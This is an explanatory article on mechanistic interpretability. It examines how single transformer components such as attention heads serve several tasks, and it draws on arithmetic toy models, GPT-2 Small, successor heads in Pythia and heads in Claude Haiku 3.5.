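# How one transformer component serves several tasks, and how later layers pick the output they need

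## What does it mean for one component to do several jobs?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind language-model assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It predicts what comes next in a text, using a very large number of small parts that belong to a few basic types. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those parts compute and how they combine to produce a model's behaviour.

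Many transformer components do more than one job, so an analyst can't label them once and rely on that label everywhere. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a component of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that helps measure the length of the current line of text and also links the two pieces into which the model splits a year such as 1776. The phrase "does several jobs" is still vague, because it fits at least three different arrangements. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a transformer works.

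### The parts of a transformer

A text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers, and this vector then passes through a stack of layers. A layer contains a set of attention heads followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which consists of neurons. None of these parts overwrites the vector. Each one computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, but the layers pass information to one another through it. At the end of the stack the vector is a plain sum:

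final vector = starting vector + everything the heads added + everything the MLPs added

The sum leaves out a normalisation step, which mostly rescales the contributions. A part "reads from" the stream by multiplying the vector by learned weights, and "writes to" the stream by adding a result. A component is an attention head, an MLP neuron or a whole MLP layer. The same components run at every token position, and the position often matters. A node is a component at one position.

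Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. Suppose a head is working at position i. It multiplies the vector there, xᵢ, by a matrix W_Q to get a "query", and multiplies the vector xⱼ at each position up to and including i by a matrix W_K to get a "key". The better a key matches the query, the more attention that position receives:

Aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) / √d

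Here d is the size of the head, often 64 or 128, and softmax is a function that turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then adds a weighted sum to the stream at position i:

head output at i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

W_V shrinks each vector to the size of the head, and W_O expands it back to the width of the stream. That width ranges from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The head has two separable parts. The QK circuit (W_Q and W_K) determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit (W_V and W_O) determines what it copies from there into the stream. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The QK circuit directs attention to the earlier "Sally", and the OV circuit copies "Sally" forward.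 If "Sally" has an attention weight of 0.9, the head's output is 0.9 times the OV circuit's output for that token, plus small contributions from the other tokens.

A neuron works at one position only and is much simpler. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write an MLP's output as a sum over its neurons, in which each neuron contributes a number times a fixed vector:

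neuron output = n · w_out, with n = g(w_in · x)

The weights w_in set what the neuron responds to, and g is a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Whatever the text, the neuron can only add more or less of the same w_out. Many recent models, among them the Llama family, use a gated version called SwiGLU, for which Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give the formula

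n = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Swish is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. The second factor can be negative, so a gated neuron can subtract w_out as well as add it. In one example, the gate responds to "a verb comes next", while w_in and w_out both lie along a direction for the word "review". When a verb is likely, the neuron amplifies the stream's existing component along that direction, whether it points towards "review" or away from it. A head has more room to carry several results because it can write in many directions, while the neuron's two opposite effects lie on a single line.

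After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score (a "logit") for every token in its vocabulary. Another softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, each score is also a sum, with one term per component. If a neuron's w_out adds 2 points to the score of "France" per unit of n, and n is 1.5, the neuron adds 3 points directly. Many components affect the scores more by changing the inputs of later components than by adding to the scores directly.

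### Terms for mechanisms and tests

A circuit is a set of components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. The "Aunt Sally" case needs one because the later head relies on an earlier head, which copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Sally" then also holds the information that "Aunt" came before, so the later head can find "Sally" by matching on "Aunt". Circuits seldom account for a behaviour completely. They typically explain 60–80% of the variation in it, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

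Researchers test such claims by interfering with a running model. Ablation means replacing a component's output with zeros or an average to see how the model's behavior changes. If ablating the earlier head stops the model from completing "Sally", the head matters for that completion. An average is often safer, since zeros can push a model into states that ordinary text never produces. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, patching an MLP output from one prompt into the run of another changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France".

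A feature is a direction in activation space, or a unit of a learned dictionary, that stands for one concept. The further a vector extends along the "review" direction above, for example, the more strongly that concept is present. A component is polysemantic if it takes part in several unrelated computations, and monosemantic if it does not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names. For a neuron to count as polysemantic for two concepts, Barez and colleagues also require that changing its activation affect the model's behaviour for both, so firing on two kinds of text is not enough.

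Superposition is one explanation for why a component does several jobs. It means storing more features or computations than there are dimensions or components, by spreading each over several of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active together, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, with each feature usually absent, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90% it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Sharing dimensions causes interference, because an active feature also registers as a weak trace of its neighbours. The network can filter out small traces, and several features are seldom active at once. It is still a hypothesis that superposition accounts for polysemantic neurons in large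 language models, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to separate the mixture by rewriting a model's activations as a few active features out of many. Its training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the total activity of the features. For the neuron that fires on both cities and dates, a successful SAE would have one feature for cities and another for dates.

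### Three arrangements that look alike

Suppose that ablating an attention head lowers performance on two tasks. Both tasks use the head, but the experiment does not show how, because the result would be the same in at least three cases. The head could do different things for the two tasks, output both results every time, or do one thing that both tasks need.

Job switching means that a component does different things in different contexts. The head in Claude Haiku 3.5 does this in ordinary text. In "1776", which the model splits into "1" and "776", it attends from the second piece to the first. In "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret". At the end of a line, it attends to the previous line break. A component shows job switching when the material stays the same but a change of context changes what the component responds to or writes. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) ran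 an experiment of this form in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*. Their prompts stated which links were present in a small network of points, and the task was to report on one link or another. In two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they switched the task by editing an early activation without changing the prompt, and the same heads then responded to different facts.

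A component has parallel outputs when it computes the results for several tasks at the same time and a later part uses one of them. Suppose a text begins "Anna is a judge from Graz." and the next sentence may start with "Her job is" or "Her home town is". Attention runs only backwards, so a head working at the full stop cannot depend on which of the two follows. If it writes both "judge" and "Graz" into the residual stream, a later part can use the one that the next sentence needs. Showing that a component works this way requires evidence that both results are present in its output whichever task follows. It also requires an intervention on the later part that chooses between them, which must switch the answer from one result to the other while the component itself is left alone. The intervention is necessary because information can be present in an activation without affecting the answer.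 *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports parallel outputs in small arithmetic models, where one node computes both a sum digit and difference digits from the same pair of numbers.

General operation means that the component does the same thing everywhere and different tasks make use of it. Researchers noticed another head in Claude Haiku 3.5 because it picks out the answer in multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues then found it active in sentiment classification and in dialogues between two speakers. In each case it appeared to copy content from a token that the model had already marked as relevant. It copies an answer letter in one text and something quite different in the next because its inputs differ, not because it switches jobs. Researchers can tell general operation from job switching when one rule, stated in advance,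 predicts what the component does on every task, including tasks that weren't used to find the rule.

That is a demanding standard, and the answer-selection head has not met it. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head is monosemantic, but they concede that they lack a description precise enough to test against every example. A loose rule can also hide real differences. The heads in Mohapatra and Bassett's experiment switch between facts, yet the single rule "respond to whichever fact the task requires" covers both conditions. Whether a head counts as switching jobs or performing one general operation therefore depends on how precise the proposed rule is, and a rule that no observation could contradict does not settle the question. Parallel outputs are easier to identify, because the test is whether two results are present at once. A head can also combine these arrangements, for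 instance by supplying two results in one context and doing something else in another.

### Sharing a channel

In telecommunications, multiplexing means sending several signals over one channel. A single cable can carry many telephone calls if each has its own frequency band or time slots, and equipment at the far end separates them again. Applied to a transformer, the term means that several results pass through one shared component and later parts can still separate them.

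Parallel outputs are like calls sent at the same time on different frequencies. They can occupy different directions in the residual stream, which later components can read separately. Job switching is closer to sharing a line by time slots. The component produces different results at different times, so later components need some indication of which one they are receiving. A general operation produces only one kind of result, so it needs no multiplexing. Selection is whatever makes later layers act on the result that fits the current task rather than the others.

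A component can also serve several tasks without keeping their outputs separate. In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues (2021) often found heads that served two set phrases at once, such as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". At either "in" or "at", such a head attends back to "keep". Its OV circuit receives only the vector for "keep", so it raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay" each time, which also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. The head's output doesn't indicate which phrase is under way, so the model needs some other contribution to the scores to prefer "mind" after "in".

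## What does sharing look like in a model small enough to check?

Arithmetic is a good place to look for shared components because an analyst can write down in advance what each step has to produce. To compute 13 + 47, for example, some part of the model must combine the 3 with the 7, and some part must carry the 1. It is hard to say as exactly what an attention head should contribute to a sentence about a judge from Graz.

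*Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) analyzes a one-layer transformer that adds five-digit numbers. The model learns the task with two, three or four attention heads, but divides the work differently depending on the number of heads. With three heads, each attends to a different pair of digits at each step. On questions without carries, ablating one head raised the loss (a measure of prediction error) from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08, so the head with the large effect evidently handles the basic digit sums. With four heads, two attend to the same digits and seem to split one task. With two heads, a single head attends to several pairs of digits at once, which suggests that it handles several tasks.

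We would expect this if components share work when there are too few for each task to have its own. But the evidence for packing is weak, because it comes from where the heads attend, which shows what a head reads but not what it writes.

### Forty-six small models

The one-layer model gets about 1% of questions wrong, mainly those in which a carry runs through several columns, as in 77778 + 22222. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2025) extends the work to deeper models and a second operation. The claim of parallel outputs in arithmetic models comes from this project, which a 2026 revision expanded to 46 models of about 10 million parameters each. The study makes no claim about large language models, which have billions of parameters.

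The models handle numbers of 5 to 15 digits, and most have two or three layers with three or four heads in each. Some learned only addition, some only subtraction, and the "mixed" models learned both. The researchers initialized 14 of the mixed models by copying a trained addition model into the first two layers and first three heads of a new model. They then trained the whole model on 80% subtraction and 20% addition.

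Of the 46 models, 29 are more than 99.999% accurate, which means fewer than ten failures per million questions on each operation they learned. The published failure counts break down as follows:

| Training | Models | Above 99.999% |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 16 | 13 |
| Subtraction only | 7 | 2 |
| Both, from random weights | 9 | 4 |
| Both, from an addition model | 14 | 10 |

Subtraction is clearly harder to learn alone. Whether starting from an addition model helps with subtraction is less clear, because the mixed models that started from addition weights differ in size and training time from those that started from random weights. With ten-digit numbers, the mixed model that started from random weights failed on 295 subtractions per million, and the one that started from addition weights failed on 7. With eleven-digit numbers, the model that started from random weights did better,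 failing on 13 per million compared with 1,120.

### What each column requires

A model reads the question one token at a time, with every digit as its own token. It then writes the answer from left to right, starting with a plus or minus sign. Quirke and colleagues sort the questions into additions, subtractions with a positive answer and subtractions with a negative answer. If D is a digit of the first number and D′ is the digit below it in the second, each class needs a different result from the pair:

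SA = (D + D′) mod 10, for addition

MD = (D − D′) mod 10, for subtraction with a positive answer

ND = (D′ − D) mod 10, for subtraction with a negative answer

Here "mod 10" means adding or removing tens until the result lies between 0 and 9. ND reverses the order because the easy way to work out 13 − 47 is to compute 47 − 13 and put a minus sign in front. Three questions with a 3 above a 7 in the units column show the difference:

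| Question | Units digit needed |
|---|---|
| 13 + 47 = +60 | SA = (3 + 7) mod 10 = 0 |
| 53 − 47 = +06 | MD = (3 − 7) mod 10 = 6 |
| 13 − 47 = −34 | ND = (7 − 3) mod 10 = 4 |

The tens digits also depend on the units. In the first question, 3 + 7 makes ten, so 1 is carried and the tens digit is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. In the second, 3 is smaller than 7, so 1 is borrowed from the tens column and the tens digit is 5 − 4 − 1 = 0. The third needs no borrow, so its tens digit is 4 − 1 = 3.

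A model that writes sums from left to right must write the leading digit first, even when that digit depends on the units column, as the leading 1 does in 44444 + 55556 = 100000. Quirke and colleagues found that the addition models first sort each column into one of three types, a classification they call ST. A column that sums to 10 or more produces a carry, one that sums to 8 or less does not, and one that sums to 9 does so only if it receives a carry from its right. Later nodes combine these types from right to left, which determines every carry at once. The two-layer addition models all follow this scheme, whatever the length of the numbers.

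Subtraction has a counterpart, MT, which records whether D is smaller than, equal to or larger than D′. If the answer is positive, a column needs a borrow when D is smaller, and when the digits are equal it passes on any borrow from the column to its right. If the answer is negative, a column needs a borrow when D is larger. The comparison in the leftmost column where the digits differ can also determine the sign of the answer. When a model uses MT for both borrows and the sign, the node that computes MT performs a general operation.

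None of these quantities indicates which class a question belongs to. Some heads get that information from the operator (a subtask labelled OPR), which distinguishes addition from subtraction. Some attend to the sign that the model has already written (SGN), which distinguishes the two kinds of subtraction.

Quirke and colleagues assign these labels mainly by ablating one node at a time and checking whether the resulting errors match those expected from losing a given subtask. In their map of a six-digit mixed model, two first-layer heads are labelled SA, MD and ND at the position where the model predicts the units digit. The other two first-layer heads there attend to the operator and the sign, and later MLPs produce the digit.

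### How much of the addition model does subtraction reuse?

The clearest counts come from a mixed model that uses 96 nodes, 48 of which started with weights from an addition model.

| Question class | All 96 nodes | The 48 inserted nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 61 | 42 |
| Subtraction, positive answer | 70 | 40 |
| Subtraction, negative answer | 53 | 29 |

Training evidently reused the addition nodes for subtraction instead of building a separate circuit. The 48 inserted nodes have 111 uses in total. If each served at most two classes, the total could not exceed 96, so at least 15 must serve all three. The inserted nodes serve 2.3 classes on average, and the other 48 nodes serve 1.5. In their map of a six-digit mixed model that also had 48 inserted nodes, Quirke and colleagues count 39 that help with two or three classes.

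Reuse is high partly because the model started with nodes that already did useful work on pairs of digits and were easy to adapt. A model trained from random weights might share less. Counts based on ablation also don't show whether a shared node switches jobs, produces several outputs in parallel, or performs one general operation.

The addition models contain a simple example of a general operation. In a five-digit model, ablating one head at one position damages four of the six answer digits. The head contributes to a carry that several columns depend on, so its effects on those digits come from a single result. By contrast, each position after the equals sign and the answer's sign is mostly used to compute the next digit.

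### Heads that cover for each other

These counts are probably too low, because averaging out one node at a time reveals only the nodes the model cannot do without. If two heads both deliver the same borrow to the next stage, removing either one changes little, so the test misses both.

Quirke and colleagues found such a gap when they reversed the procedure, keeping the nodes on their map and destroying the activity of all the others. The mapped nodes were enough to preserve accuracy in a five-digit addition model. In six-digit and eight-digit mixed models, they were enough for addition but not for subtraction. The researchers then restored the other nodes in groups, and subtraction recovered when they restored a small group of last-layer heads that deliver borrows redundantly.

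A similar backup exists within addition. One five-digit model computes a carry early, then computes a simpler version of it when it calculates the hundreds digit. Activation patching showed that the model uses the earlier value only when the two disagree. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the model first learned the simpler calculation, which was enough for most questions, and added the correction later in training.

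So even in a model this small, a list of nodes that passed single ablations was not a complete circuit, which matters for any safety claim that treats such a list as complete. The missing heads belonged to the operation the model learned after addition, so an analyst who checked the map only on addition would have found nothing wrong.

### Three answers or two ingredients?

The two heads labelled SA, MD and ND are the best candidates for parallel outputs, and the transformer's architecture largely rules out job switching for them. In the first layer, the vector at each position contains only that position's token and its place in the sequence. The operator can influence a first-layer head only if the head attends to it, and these heads attend to the digits. Their queries come from the answer digit the model has just written, which carries little information about the class. The heads should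 therefore write nearly the same output for 13 + 47 and 13 − 47. This argument doesn't extend to the position of the answer's sign, where some first-layer heads attend to the operator as well as to digits.

Quirke and colleagues reason similarly. A node that serves all three classes cannot distinguish them, so they hypothesise that it writes all three results into the residual stream. For 3 and 7, it would write 0, 6 and 4 every time, and a later part of the model would use one of them.

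The formula for an attention head suggests a different reading, which Quirke and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose that a head's attention weights stay the same whatever the two digits are. Its output is then a sum of one term for each digit:

head output = f(D) + g(D′)

Here f(D) is the attention weight on the first digit times the OV circuit's output for that digit, and g(D′) is the corresponding product for the second digit. Each function depends only on its own digit. The plain sum D + D′ can be written in this form, but SA cannot, because it also drops by 10 whenever the sum reaches 10, and whether that happens depends on both digits.

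Scoring the possible answers does not get round the problem. Suppose a later part reads a score for each digit k from 0 to 9 as a linear function of the head's output. Every score then has the form

score of k = F_k(D) + G_k(D′)

For any fixed D, the correct digit takes each value from 0 to 9 exactly once as D′ runs from 0 to 9. The sum of the correct digit's scores over all 100 pairs therefore contains every F_k(D) exactly once and, by the same reasoning, every G_k(D′) exactly once. The digit one higher than the correct one, counting 0 as one higher than 9, also takes each value once, so its scores have the same sum. If the correct digit always had the higher score, its sum would be larger. So no linear reading of such a head can pick the correct digit for every pair, and the same proof works for MD and ND.

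A later nonlinear step, most likely an MLP, has to finish the calculation. The head may only supply shared inputs, with f(3) marking a 3 in the first number and g(7) marking a 7 in the second. The MLP would combine these with information about the operator and the sign to produce 0, 6 or 4. If so, the head performs one general operation, copying the two digits of a column, and all three question classes use it. "Polysemantic" would then describe how many question classes the head affects rather than how many results it computes.

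The two accounts are easy to confuse. If a head only copies the two digits, writing them along separate directions, a linear probe can still recover both 3 + 7 = 10 and 3 − 7 = −4, so finding both quantities doesn't prove that the head produces parallel outputs. Changing one quantity while holding the other fixed, and seeing only the matching operation go wrong, wouldn't distinguish the accounts either, since copied digits allow the same result. The three supposed answers also aren't independent, because MD and ND always add up to 10 unless both are 0, and so carry the same information.

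The blog post *2 digit subtraction* describes a one-layer transformer that uses the same calculation for positive and negative answers, with the inputs swapped for negative ones. The model treats each number from 0 to 99 as a single token. After it writes the sign, one head attends to the larger number and another to the smaller. Each head adds its own contribution to the neurons' inputs, and the ReLU then combines the two. Replacing the neurons' inputs with fitted formulas based on this account reduced accuracy only from 99.94% to 99.92%.

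The account of what happens after the ReLU is weaker. The first formula for the neurons' outputs gave 19.79% accuracy, and it reached 98.79% only after the author strengthened one of its terms. The model differs from those of Quirke and colleagues because it handles whole numbers and its heads attend to different positions depending on the sign. Still, neither head contains the finished difference.

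In one mixed model, the researchers reset the useful heads to their addition weights every 100 training steps, and the finished model still failed on only 8 subtractions per million. In another, they reset the MLPs as well, and the model failed on 3,120 per million. This suggests that heads that learned addition can be used for subtraction almost unchanged while the MLPs cannot, so the heads probably do something common to both tasks. But the comparison uses only one model of each kind, with four heads per layer in the first and three in the second. Both models also had layers beyond the copied ones that were free to learn subtraction independently.

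There is evidence on the other side. The proof assumes fixed attention, but attention can change with the digits because each digit affects its own key. A head that attends more strongly to a 9 than to a 2 no longer writes a sum of separate terms. In a five-digit addition model, Quirke and colleagues plotted head outputs along the directions in which they varied most. For some heads, the points fell into three groups that matched the three ST types.

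Fixed attention cannot produce exactly that plot. The pairs (2, 7) and (3, 7) sum to 9 and 10 and belong in different groups, so f(2) and f(3) must differ. But (2, 8) and (3, 8) both sum to at least 10 and belong in the same group, so f(2) and f(3) must be equal. Either the attention of those heads changes with the digits, or the groups are less tight than they look when the plot includes every pair. These heads classify carries in a model that only adds, so the plot does not establish what the SA, MD and ND heads do, but it is a reason not to assume fixed attention without checking.

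An analyst could settle the question by measuring one of the disputed heads directly. They would run all 100 pairs of digits in each question class, keep the other digits as constant as possible, and record the head's attention weights and output. They would then take each output, subtract the average for its D and the average for its D′, and add back the overall average. This leaves the part of the output that depends on the combination of the two digits. If almost nothing remains, the head supplies information about each digit separately, which later layers must combine. If a good deal remains, and it predicts SA, MD and ND separately in every class, the head supplies those three answers already computed. Patching only this remainder from one question into another would then show whether later layers use it. The measurement needs no new training, because *QuantaMaths*, a public repository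 of these models, includes the weights of a six-digit mixed model and data on its attention.

### Getting from the digits to the right answer

Whichever account is correct, something must make the model write 0 for the addition and 6 or 4 for the subtractions. In 2025 Quirke and colleagues described a simple form of selection, in which heads that attend to the operator and the sign pass on the question's class, and the MLPs use it to keep one result and filter out the rest. The 2026 revision tested selection on a single six-digit mixed model, trained with one random seed, and the results were more complicated than the 2025 description.

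The selector state is the set of activations that carry information about the question's class. Patching the full selector state from an addition into a subtraction made the model write the addition digit in 96% of cases. If one direction encodes the class, moving the activations along it should have the same effect, but no single direction flipped any answer. The full selector state is therefore enough to change the operation, but the model spreads the relevant information over many dimensions.

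The figure of 0.96 should be read with care because patching a full state copies everything in it. If the state already held traces of the finished addition digit, the patch would succeed partly by delivering the answer. The failure of single directions is easier to interpret. It is evidence against the idea that an analyst could find the model's "subtract" direction and turn it up or down. Selection may work differently in language models, where often no single token names the task.

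Quirke and colleagues also compared the directions the model uses to represent carries and borrows, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The borrow directions for the two kinds of subtraction have a cosine of about 0.9, while the carry direction for addition has a cosine of only about 0.21 with the borrow direction. Both kinds of signal feed the same last-layer stage, which combines them with the digit results.

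The wide angle between carries and borrows would let the model hold both at once with little interference, as parallel outputs require. A positive-answer subtraction needs a borrow when the top digit is smaller, as with 3 above 7, and a negative-answer subtraction needs one when the top digit is larger, as with 7 above 3. But if the model always wrote both kinds of borrow along one shared direction, every pair of unequal digits would produce the same total, and later layers could not tell which borrow was present.

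At a cosine of 0.9, the two directions are only about a third as far apart as they would be at right angles, if the two signals are equally strong. It would make more sense for the model to write only the borrow that fits the current class. If it does, selection begins before the last layer, and the parts that write the borrow are closer to job switching than to parallel outputs.

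## Do attention heads in language models really do several unrelated things?

The arithmetic models learned only addition and subtraction, so their heads had little opportunity to perform unrelated tasks. A language model's heads process news reports, code, recipes and conversations. Researchers usually find a head while studying one narrow task and name it after what it does there. To check whether the name fits, they have to examine it on a broad sample of text.

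### Two roles in one prompt

An early case comes from 2023, when researchers were studying how a small model fills in docstrings, the notes that describe Python functions. The model had four attention layers and no MLPs, and was trained on English text and Python code. If a function takes the arguments load, size, files and last, its docstring lists them in that order, each on a line that begins with ":param". After the lines for "load" and "size", the correct name to follow the third ":param" is "files". The model predicts the right name in about 75% of such cases.

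Head 1.4 (layer 1, head 4, counting both from zero) helps in two ways. In the function's list of arguments, at the comma after "size", it attends to the word before the comma and copies information about "size" to the comma's position. A later head passes this on to the position of "files", which then holds the information that "size" came before. In the docstring, at the third ":param", head 1.4 attends to the word that followed the previous ":param", which is again "size". Heads in the last layer can then attend to the argument after "size", and they copy "files" into the prediction.

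At the comma, head 1.4 acts as a previous-token head, though it also attends to other recent tokens. At ":param" it acts as an induction head, the usual name for heads like the later one in the "Aunt Sally" example. Patching supported both roles. When the researchers replaced the head's output at either position with its output from a prompt with different argument names, the model's preference for "files" shrank. The whole circuit recovers at most half of the model's performance, so this account of the task is incomplete.

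To check whether the two roles were limited to docstrings, researchers then ran the head on 5,000 prompts from the model's training data. This gave about 5 million rows of attention weights, one for each position. They assigned a row to a behaviour if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the pattern. Attending to the last few tokens was the most common behaviour. Inactivity, in which the head attends to the markers at the start and end of a text, was second, and patterns that fitted none of the definitions were third.

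Many of the unclassified rows were quite regular. At a line break followed by three spaces, about 87% of rows went unclassified, and the researchers believe that most of them show another behaviour, attending from an indented line to an earlier line with deeper indentation. The current token did not determine the pattern, so the surrounding text must also affect what the head does. That makes head 1.4 a fairly good example of job switching. In some rows, the head attended to both recent tokens and an induction target, and wrote information from both places at once. This is what parallel outputs would look like, but the classification can't show whether later heads use both.

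To test whether the behaviours matter, the researchers also wrote prompts in which predicting the obvious next token seemed to depend on one of them. They then ablated the head's attention at the relevant position by making it attend only to the start-of-text marker.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct before | Correct after | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
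| Attending to deeper indentation | 50 | 100% | 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attending to recent tokens | 50 | 100% | 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

These effects are large, and ablating the head at other positions in the same prompts did little. The model relies on one head in three ways, but it is less clear how often it does so in ordinary text, because the prompts came from templates written to bring the behaviours out. The researchers also tried to work out how the head's weights produce such different patterns, without much success.

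### All 144 heads of GPT-2 Small

Researchers noticed head 1.4 because it appeared twice in one circuit, so it may not be typical. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues studied how common such heads are. They examined every head in GPT-2 Small, a model with about 100 million parameters and 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, and estimated that at least 90% are polysemantic.

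For each layer they trained an SAE on the outputs of all 12 heads joined end to end. A feature in such an SAE is a long list of numbers with one block for each head, and the size of a block indicates how much of the feature comes from that head:

share of head k = length of block k / sum of the lengths of all 12 blocks

For each head, an annotator read the passages that most strongly activated each of the ten features in which that head's share was highest, then judged whether the ten features had a common theme.

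| The head's top ten features | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.5% |
| Clearly two groups | 4 | 2.7% |
| Everything else | 118 | 81.9% |

The 90% figure counts every head outside the top row as doing several jobs. It falls to about 85% if the eight heads with minor exceptions count as doing one job. Head 8.1 is one of the candidates for a single job, since its features all seem to involve copying prepositions such as "with" and "from" that occurred earlier in the text.

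Kissane and colleagues checked one polysemantic head without using the SAE. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it repeats digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also completes the random-looking strings at the end of web addresses. They built a set of prompts for each task and ablated the layer's heads one at a time. Ablating head 10.2 raised the loss most on both tasks. This is good evidence that head 10.2 is polysemantic, but they judged the other heads only by reading their features.

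Ten features is a small sample from an SAE that has many thousands. If a head has one dominant role and several minor ones, features from the dominant role can fill all ten places, so ten related features are only weak evidence that the head has a single job. Kissane and colleagues argue that finding even one unrelated feature among the ten is stronger evidence, because it is enough to dispute that the head has a single job. By that reasoning, their estimate is a lower bound.

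The method can also make a single job look like several, so the estimate is not quite a lower bound. SAEs tend to produce narrow features. In a smaller model, Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features that each represent a prediction, made by induction, that one particular word comes next. An annotator who knows about induction will group these together, but features that share a less familiar operation may seem unrelated. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed such patterns, and that some of the features may be artefacts of the SAE.

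### A head that counts and writes acronyms

Another approach is to start with a head whose job seems obvious and see what else it does. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, studied heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "first" into "second". They computed from the weights what a head would add to the scores if it attended only to a given token. They called it a successor head if, for more than half of the tokens in eight kinds of sequence, the next item got a higher score than any other item in that sequence. They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

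They then took the strongest such head in Pythia-1.4B, an open model, and ran the model on 128 passages from The Pile, a large public collection of text. At each position they replaced the head's direct contribution to the final scores with an average. The first column below covers cases where this replacement hurt the prediction of the correct next token more than doing the same to any other head. The second breaks down the total amount by which the head reduced the model's loss.

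| Behaviour | Cases where this head mattered most | Share of the loss it reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Next item in a sequence | 43.4% | 38.2% |
| Acronym | 23.8% | 10.8% |
| Later item in a sequence | 18.9% | 10.5% |
| Copying an earlier token | Negligible | 11.7% |
| Other | 14% | 28.7% |

In one acronym case, the text is "Generalized Single Step Single Solve (" and the correct next token is "GS". In a "later item" case, the head attends to "first" and the text continues with "third".

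The head probably does fewer separate jobs than the table suggests. Its weights favour all later items in a sequence over earlier ones, so one mechanism could support both "second" and "third" after "first". Together, those two rows make up 62% of the cases in which the head mattered most. Acronyms are harder to explain this way, because counting doesn't help a model pick out the first letter of a word. Gould and colleagues described the combination of succession and acronyms as the cleanest example then known of a polysemantic component in a large language model.

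However, their definitions are loose. A case counts as an acronym if the last letter of the correct token matches the first letter of the token the head attends to most, which will sometimes happen by chance. A case counts as copying if the correct token is any of the five the head attends to most. The study explains in detail how the head produces the next item in a sequence, but gives no comparable account of the acronyms.

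### Three heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

These studies all predate 2025 and concern models that are very small by current standards. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues asked similar questions about Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model. Their tool shows where a head attends across many texts. It also breaks each attention score down into pairs of features, one at the position the head works from and one at the position it attends to. They reached a different answer for each of the three heads they examined most closely.

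The line-width head, which attends to line breaks, split years and split words, is the clearest candidate for a head with several jobs. Earlier work had described only its role in measuring lines. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found few examples that didn't fit one of the three behaviours.

Two of the three tasks could be the same, because "1" + "776" and "interpret" + "ability" both join what the tokenizer has split. To see whether the head processes them in the same way, the researchers collected its queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens on which it wrote most strongly. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three sets of vectors, the years, split words and line breaks formed separate clusters. This counts against a single joining operation but doesn't rule one out, because vectors can differ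 in ways that don't affect the attention score. Luger and colleagues also use the method to suggest hypotheses rather than to test them.

Even a well-separated behaviour can have limits that don't show up in its examples. When the head attended to a year, most of the attention score came from a feature for the token "1" combined with a feature for the three digits after it. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 this way, so the head should attend to all of them. But when the researchers tried one year after another in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only to years from 1000 to 1986. They don't explain the cut-off, which wasn't apparent from the attention patterns or the breakdown into features.

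A more direct test would be to build three heads that each perform one of the behaviours and check whether together they reproduce the original head's output. Luger and colleagues propose this as future work. An ablation for each behaviour, like those on head 1.4, would also help, because separate clusters don't show how much the model relies on each behaviour.

The answer-selection head is less specialised than it first appeared. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked a model when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options. A small group of heads attended to the option that carried a "correct answer" feature. When the researchers suppressed this feature on the right option and added it to a wrong one, the model's answers shifted. They cautioned that they named heads for their role on the prompt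 being studied and did not expect them to play only that role elsewhere. A later post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's research site, counts a head as an answer-selection head even if answer selection is only one of its mechanisms.

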